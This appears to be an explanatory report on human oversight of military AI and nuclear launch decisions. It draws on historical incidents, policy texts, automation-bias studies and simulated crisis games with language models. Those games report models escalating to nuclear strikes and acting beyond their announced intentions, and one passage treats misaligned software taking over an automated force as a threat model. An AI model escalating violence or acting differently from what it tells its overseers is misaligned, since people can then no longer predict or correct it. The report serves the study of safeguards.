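**Coded locks** keep the people who hold a weapon from using it without permission. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, because he feared that a foreign army or a local commander might seize one. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong codes. The British navy has always trusted the crews of its missile submarines instead of relying on such locks, because a submarine might have to act after London had been destroyed.

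**Delegation before a crisis** provides for the possibility that the leader dies before giving an order. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or means to reach him. His two successors kept versions of the arrangement. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to every submarine commander, who opens it only if the government appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Perimeter system also passed launch authority to officers once its conditions were met. In each case the leader gave up the power to reconsider so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing one person. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which gives a weak nuclear state a motive to go further and delegate to software.

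However well decision rights are divided, the division does not show how likely an accidental nuclear launch is. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that governments set a limit on that probability, as regulators do for nuclear reactor accidents, and suggests one accidental launch in 10 million years as an example. Analysts would start with an event such as false data from an AI model, then estimate the chance that each later check fails. Suppose such an event happens once a year, back-up systems miss it one time in 1,000, officers pass it on one time in 100 and the president acts on it one time in 10. The risk of a launch is then one in a million a year, ten times the example limit. If the same faulty software also shapes what the officers see, they might pass the error on half the time, which would raise the risk to one in 20,000 a year.

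Under this method, a person who approves is one check among several, and may be a poor one. But nobody has launched on a false warning, so there is no record for estimating the president's share of the risk. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures badly, and that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. It can still reveal that two checks depend on the same software, which is useful to know whatever the exact figures are.

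### When no subordinate can refuse

Launching a missile from its silo requires two people to agree, but a commander may soon be able to use a thousand drones without anyone else's agreement. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, examines what armed forces lose when machines replace people in the chain of command.

When a general orders the capture of an island, staff and junior officers break this into smaller orders until someone steers a particular ship to a particular beach. Each of them normally obeys, but can also question an order that does not fit what the unit sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". A mistaken or criminal order from the top therefore meets some resistance on the way down.

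Machines that always obey remove human resistance to orders one layer of command at a time. In the US Air Force's programme for drones that accompany fighters, one crewed aircraft directs several uncrewed ones, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" and divides the work among a swarm. If armed forces automate the layers above as well, a single person may end up commanding a force that carries out every order. A foreign hacker, a leader attempting a coup, or the software itself, if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, could then control the force by taking over that position. Torges expects the danger to grow well before that extreme, because it depends on how few positions control a decisive share of the force.

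He derives three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice.

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography can prove who sent an order, and engineers can harden the systems that carry it.
- **Containment** limits the damage from one compromised position. No single position should reach too much of the force, and the whole force should not share one vulnerability.
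- **Soundness of command** is a check on the order itself. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or those further down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, since both keep others from taking over their forces. Soundness of command limits what the commanders themselves can do, and usually requires their consent. American nuclear practice fits this account well. The locks and the two-person rule bind everyone below the president, who faces no comparable check.

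The importance of the argument depends on how often people actually refuse orders. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. At My Lai in 1968, by contrast, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and few of the soldiers there refused to take part. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard against an atrocity by one unit, but it is more valuable against a coup because the plotters need many units and cannot be sure of all of them.

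The analogy with nuclear weapons also has limits. No leader has used them since 1945, so a slow and elaborate procedure causes little disruption day to day. Drones fly every day, and an army that needed two signatures for each flight would soon drop the rule. The rule would be easier to keep if it applied only to large releases, for example when a commander wants to launch more than a hundred armed drones at once. Building drones that refuse illegal orders is harder, because the software has to recognise such orders, and an enemy could exploit that by making a target look like a hospital.

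Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks it unlikely that rogue AI will overthrow governments by military force. But he regards poorly controlled AI in military use as a present and large-scale threat, and expects many remedies for it to help against the more extreme cases too. The case for containment and a second signature does not depend on whether he is right about a takeover, because both also guard against hackers and ambitious generals, who are already familiar problems.

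### What the official wordings require

Official rules use similar wording to require different decision rights. The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The latest published version took effect in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, but no new version has become public, so the 2023 text is still the one to rely on.

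The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they can do this by activating it and setting its limits, without controlling it manually or approving each attack. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request input from an operator. Senior officials must also approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

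The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or software that only advises, so it excludes two of the systems in the table, the targeting adviser and the nuclear warning system. Its forthcoming version may shift emphasis. The White House memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which in Torges's terms is closer to integrity of command than to soundness. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places accountability for military AI inside the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

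A UN group of government experts has spent years drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), makes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for the lawful use of such weapons. Under this version, states should ensure such judgement and control through several measures.

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
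- People limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures are more specific than the American wording and cover the rights to set limits and to stop. They do not include a right to approve each attack, and could hardly do so, because a weapon that needed a person's approval for every target would no longer count as autonomous. Because of the words "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after an hour meets the measure even if nobody can recall it during that hour.

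*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers at a meeting in January asked for stronger wording, under which people must always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Others objected to the word "significantly", which would let a system make smaller changes to its mission by itself.

Türkiye wanted a looser requirement for human control. As the experts were finishing their report in September 2026, its delegate said that the references to control and judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. This is a fair reading of the December text, which does not require such control. Türkiye went further and said that the text permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection,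 within limits a person has already authorised. A drone that fires to protect itself could start a flash war, even if a person approved those limits months earlier.

At the same session, the chair distinguished between attack planners choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and choosing a class, such as enemy tanks. If they choose a class and the system selects which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Choosing a particular formation comes close to approving an attack, while choosing a class only limits what the system may attack.

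The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) takes a stricter position. It wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restrict the others to military objectives "by nature". A tank or a military radar qualifies, but a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and a machine may not detect when they leave. The ICRC's rules would thus keep the hardest judgements away from the machine. They are easier to check than a duty of "appropriate" judgement because inspectors can examine what a weapon can recognise. But they would still let an autonomous weapon select which tank to destroy without human approval.

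### Commanding the mission

Perhaps armed forces should stop presenting approval of each attack as the main safeguard if no official wording requires it. Hepworth and colleagues make this case in proposing "meaningful human command". They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple, closely supervised machines, and that it becomes a constraint as people move from controlling robots to commanding them.

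One proposed model is mission command, which many Western armies say they practise. The commander explains the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and monitors progress, while subordinates decide how to achieve the result. For a group of drones, the officer would have the right to activate them, set limits, stop them and delegate, but would not approve each attack. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* places the main point of control earlier, in the system's design, because real-time supervision cannot reliably make up for a bad design.

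One officer cannot study 200 separate targets in an hour, so careful limits on area, time and type of target probably prevent more harm than 200 hurried approvals. Such limits also suit drones that lose their radio link.

Suppose an officer orders a swarm to destroy the air-defence radars in a valley, and an hour later refugees stop for the night beside one of them. The mission is still lawful and the radar still fits the order, yet this strike may now be wrong. Under mission command, a human lieutenant who saw the refugees could hold fire, because the commander trusts subordinates to use their initiative. A drone that recognises only radars can't detect the refugees and hold fire because of them, and the officer may never learn that they are there. The proposal delegates as mission command does, but without the subordinate's judgement that made delegation safe.

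ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) observes that autonomy is most useful when communications fail and decisions have to be fast, which is also when no person is available as a fail-safe. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to preserve human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, warns that responsibility becomes hard to assign as authority moves towards design and programming, because it spreads across designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say clearly who caused an outcome.

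A workable division would let the commander authorise the mission while keeping a human veto over the strikes most likely to go wrong, such as those near civilians or on targets that move into a populated area. If the communications link fails, the weapon would hold or abort those strikes and could continue with the others. An enemy could exploit this by parking radars next to apartment blocks, and armies would lose some targets. The arrangement also relies on software to detect that a strike has become doubtful, and the software may fail to do so.

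Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how many errors it catches. If software misidentifies 2 percent of 200 targets, four strikes will hit the wrong thing unless someone stops them. A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents two of those strikes, while one who approves every target within seconds prevents none.

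## What time pressure does to human checks

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how long they have to look. Simple arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on that time for a missile warning and for a queue of proposed targets.

### Two time budgets

Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of a ballistic missile at 10 to 30 minutes. A missile from a silo on another continent takes about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about 10. A government that wants to launch its own silo missiles before the attack lands has to fit every step below into that time. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, wrote that American warning officers have about three minutes for a first assessment and that silo missiles could leave about five minutes after the president's order. The times for the other steps are rough assumptions.

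| Step | Silo on another continent (minutes) | Submarine near the coast (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Satellites detect the launch | −1 | −1 |
| Officers assess the alarm | −3 | −3 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | −5 | −5 |
| The order goes out and missiles launch | −5 | −5 |
| Missiles get clear before impact | −2 | −2 |
| Left for judgement | 14 | −6 |

Fourteen minutes is generous. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". A bad connection, or a disagreement between satellites and radars, could easily use up the other eight. In the submarine case there is no time at all, and faster software cannot fix this, because even an instant assessment would leave the president three minutes short.

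A country with missile submarines hidden at sea does not have to meet this deadline, because it can wait until it knows whether warheads have exploded and still retaliate. A policy of waiting would give a president far more time than any improvement in warning software, but the country might lose its silo missiles.

For a targeting queue, let *S* be the number of reviewers on duty, *T* the minutes in the period, *f* the share of their time they can spend on checking, *R* the number of recommendations and *k* the number of people who must check each one. The time available for each check is *S* × *T* × *f* / (*R* × *k*).

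Suppose a targeting cell of 20 people, like the US Army corps cell in the Maven exercises, received 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, the number of targets US forces struck on the first day against Iran. If half of the cell worked at any time, spent a third of their time on checking, and two people had to agree on each target, each reviewer would have 2.4 minutes per target. The real campaign had far more staff, so this is not an estimate for Iran. If better software doubled the recommendations and the staff stayed the same, the time for each check would fall to 72 seconds.

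### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the nuclear loop usually have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed, and the system rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He decided within about five minutes, before Soviet radars could have confirmed or refuted it. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

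Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the system and knew how immature it was. He also thought that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and the computer took neither point into account.

The reliability rating meant little by itself. Suppose a warning system detects 99 of 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, but they also need outside knowledge like Petrov's even more, because their own expectations make the alarm easier to believe.

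Expectation misled the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members took it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. According to the navy's investigation, he had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

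The investigators blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. The interface made the error harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display and say the answer aloud. The crew made the error even though the system held the data that would have corrected it.

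The Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew queried the aircraft's identification signal and received no answer. A British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer had ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired by itself.

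A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. They had little choice, with a minute to decide and little information beyond what was on their screens. Petrov had similarly little time, but he also had a reason, independent of his screen, to doubt what it showed.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, it reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. The officers who reviewed its output were not responding to an incoming missile, but one described spending about 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day. They mainly checked whether the target was a man.

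At that rate, one person would take a little over 200 working hours, or about five weeks, to review all 37,000 names. The magazine also reported an internal sample check in which Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would be wrong about roughly 3,700 people. Keating repeats the magazine's description of the reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

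The Israeli military rejects these allegations, which come from anonymous officers. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have fixed the review. Lavender's likely mistakes were civilian men whose phone use or contacts resembled a militant's, and checking the target's sex could not identify them. In their account, the time pressure also came from commanders who wanted more targets, so those commanders could have relaxed it.

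### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) sets out the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

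1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
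5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, and Beijing might have settled for a protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. It is also not public how long anyone had to check the report, so the case is weaker evidence about time pressure than about trust.

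Keating calls it a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, but the officers who received the report may not have known that AI had written it. They trusted a colleague and saw a familiar format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad analysts, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

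If the report had labeled the parts that came from a chatbot and linked to the raw intelligence, the first reader could have checked those parts against it, as the last readers did. CNN found no single standard in the US military or intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab at about 10:45 a.m. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of children; other counts are as low as 150. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials told The New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. Because the Pentagon had used Maven in the campaign, many people concluded that AI had picked the school.

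Reporting since then mostly points to other causes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list US Central Command had built up over decades. Human analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information and no older image for comparison, they had little reason to doubt it.

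Investigators found that someone had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that military systems had not exchanged data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the Minab strike did not necessarily involve the Maven tools that run on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

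There is good evidence that outdated information led to the strike and that the military used AI widely that day, but nobody has shown publicly that AI proposed this target. The claims that AI was not to blame come largely from unnamed or former officials, and the Pentagon has withheld the findings that could settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that its findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

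AI may still have contributed indirectly. When a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, its staff need to recheck 1,000 files and can more easily miss an outdated one. Lawfare makes the general point that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. No public account gives the time anyone spent looking at the Minab file, so AI's indirect contribution remains an inference.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene, Oliverio reported. The Minab strike fits that argument poorly, because the error seems to have entered through a slow process in which people had years to find it. Albergotti argues that software could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images. In common practice, however, reviewers asked for such a comparison only after noticing something odd,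 so the check depended on someone first noticing the change it was meant to find. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison in this case.

### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what it fails to report. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it.

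Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little training, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a warship. But professionals are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with advice that they believed came from AI. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Like intelligence analysts, radiologists search images for small signs, but those in the study faced no enemy and no deadline.

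The largest study with a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking AI suggestions. But the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it cannot show that teaching people about AI would change how much they rely on it.

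*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) simulated the pressure of a strike decision more closely. Participants saw images of combatants and civilians for less than a second each, then classified one and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. The participants were civilians, but like a tired operator with a blurred video feed, they had seen too little to be sure.

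None of these experiments varied the time limit, so they show that people over-trust machines but not how much worse a deadline makes it. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues varied the time limit in a study using logic puzzles, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were useful, and people who generally over-relied on AI used it differently from those who did not. This suggests that a naval interface that works in a calm test may not work in a crisis. Few published tests put serving officers under realistic deadlines, but armed forces could run such tests in their own exercises.

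Deferring to a machine is a mistake only when the machine's judgement is worse than the person's. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to improve results where people alone outperformed AI and to worsen them where AI alone did better. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A hurried analyst who deferred to that version was replacing a better judgement with a worse one. Newer software may be more accurate than analysts, in which case a hurried override would be the larger risk.

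Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example where engineers long ago chose automatic over manual control. Under the navy's manual, the pilot of an F/A-18 being catapulted from an aircraft carrier must stay out of the loop and watch closely, because the flight computer sets the angle better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

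### Whether a rushed check only shifts the blame

Some critics go further and argue that a human check under pressure protects the institution more than the people its system might harm. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, an operator with little real control absorbs the blame to protect the system and its makers. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable.

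Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, makes the military version of this argument. He imagines soldiers who have a vague report linking a threat to a white van when a white van appears. If the driver's behaviour contains systematic clues, he argues, engineers can build them into a model, and otherwise the soldier is guessing under stress. He responds similarly to the objection that war is too unpredictable for software, arguing that a situation too strange for a model trained on large amounts of data will probably also be too strange for a frightened person with seconds to act.

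Santoro's argument holds for a person who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". That describes the Patriot crews, but Petrov had more information than his system, as did the officials who went back to the raw intelligence about the Chinese ship. Santoro also assumes too quickly that because engineers can in principle model a clue, they will have done so. Nobody had built into the Soviet system the idea that a first strike would not consist of only five missiles.

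Blame does not always fall on the operator. The US Navy court-martialled nobody over Flight 655 and later gave the captain a medal for his service in command of the ship. Blame can also spread among designers, analysts and commanders until no one is held responsible. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would extend this distinction to the people who design, buy and test a system. This would help only if someone can establish afterwards what each of them did.

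### Making the check worth having

Training is the usual reply to the critics. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to train operators because they control who uses a system and can drill those users. The most useful drills probably include deliberate failures, so that operators see the software go wrong before they depend on it. In a small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced such failures checked an automated aid's advice more carefully, but some still followed it when it was wrong.

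Skills can also fade when people stop using them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, but an analyst who has spent two years approving software's choices may similarly struggle to make those choices when the software fails.

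Designers can build interfaces that make people think before they agree with the machine. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. Commanders in a hurry will dislike them too. Nadibaidze's *Map of Practices* (2025) collected advice from a group of 47 specialists, including lawyers, soldiers and engineers. They wanted interfaces that separate the human's tasks from the machine's and show when a system is not working as planned, and they warned against reducing people to "a veto or nominal approval". This is expert opinion rather than a test of results, but it is consistent with the experiments.

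Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has changed Maven since Minab so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The software does this extra check without taking any of the human reviewer's time, but the check will not help if the database it relies on is out of date.

Friction suits a targeting queue but not a ship's missile defence. For a queue, a force could also set a minimum time for each check and let that limit the number of targets. With a five-minute minimum, the 20-person cell described earlier could process at most 480 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find about twice as many reviewers or drop the weaker half of the list. The rule is easy to audit from computer logs, but it guarantees only that a file was open for five minutes, not that anyone read it.

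The remaining response is to exercise judgement before the crisis. Santoro wants commanders and designers to decide in peacetime how many missed threats and how much civilian harm they will accept, and to build those limits into the system. Operators would stop second-guessing individual decisions and instead watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, such as a sudden change in the kind of target it proposes. This monitoring would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a single misclassified aircraft is not a sign of drift.

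Minab shows the other weakness, which is that an early judgement can go out of date. The Pentagon had made its judgement about that compound well before the war, with lawyers and analysts and without time pressure, but the site changed afterwards. An early judgement therefore needs an expiry date. A target file could lapse after a fixed period unless someone renewed it, and software could compare current images of every target with the ones the analysts used, without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. Reviewers would then spend the few minutes before a strike on the files where something had changed.

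## Whether AI systems keep to limits in simulated crises

People who are short of time tend to accept a machine's recommendations, so what machines recommend in a crisis matters. Because nobody can safely test this in a real crisis, researchers put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into simulated ones and record which actions they select.

### How a simulated crisis works

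1. Researchers write a scenario and give the model a role, either as a country's leader or as an adviser.
2. They offer it a menu of actions, usually between five and 30, which may run from peace talks to nuclear attack.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and picks one or more actions.
4. If the game has several turns, a program works out the results, reports them to every player and starts the next turn.
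5. The researchers score the choices, for instance by counting nuclear threats or by giving each action a number of points.
6. They repeat the scenario, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Scoring the actions involves judgement. A points system from 2024, which later researchers borrowed, gives the most peaceful actions −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so 30 of the most peaceful actions cancel out one nuclear attack.

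A test with few runs can miss dangerous behaviour. A model that launches a nuclear attack in one game out of ten, on average, has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten games without launching one.

### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

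On every turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate accidents, the program replaced nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones with a probability of 5 to 15 percent.

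The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model appeared 14 times, since a game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Level reached or exceeded | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
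| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a nuclear strike in 95 percent of the games. Payne's count appears to include two threats on the menu that rank above a first strike, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower.

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which the scenario included a warning of an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear choice into all-out war. Claude never reached it in 14 appearances. This may reflect a firm limit, but a model that chose all-out war in one game out of ten would still have a 23 percent chance of never choosing it in that many appearances.

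No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

The games also tested whether models do what they announce. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which includes the first nuclear strike, its actions exceeded them 70 percent of the time, so a rival who relied on its early record would have underestimated how far it would go.

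### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline other than a general 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. In 11 of those 12, one side won outright by building a large enough lead, often well before the deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it chose a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

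The deadline games also had more alarming stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In one scenario, the leaders were told that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the same scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, which suggests the deadline itself mattered.

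But this time pressure differed from the kind that Petrov or the Patriot crews faced. The models had as long to reason as before, but the game now had a last turn. Nobody could retaliate after it, so a nuclear strike on that turn had few consequences for the attacker. In a real war, the other side could still retaliate afterwards. The finding applies best to a leader who believes that a defeat will be final.

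### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports less worrying results from a much larger test. The researchers gave 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each scenario was a single question with a fixed set of answers. The researchers varied which country the model advised, added alarming sentences to some versions and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

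In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

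The models often changed their answers between runs, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use one as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once and is advised to make a nuclear threat cannot know whether the model would advise the same if asked again. Consistency alone does not make a model safe, though, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

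### Strikes that the law forbids

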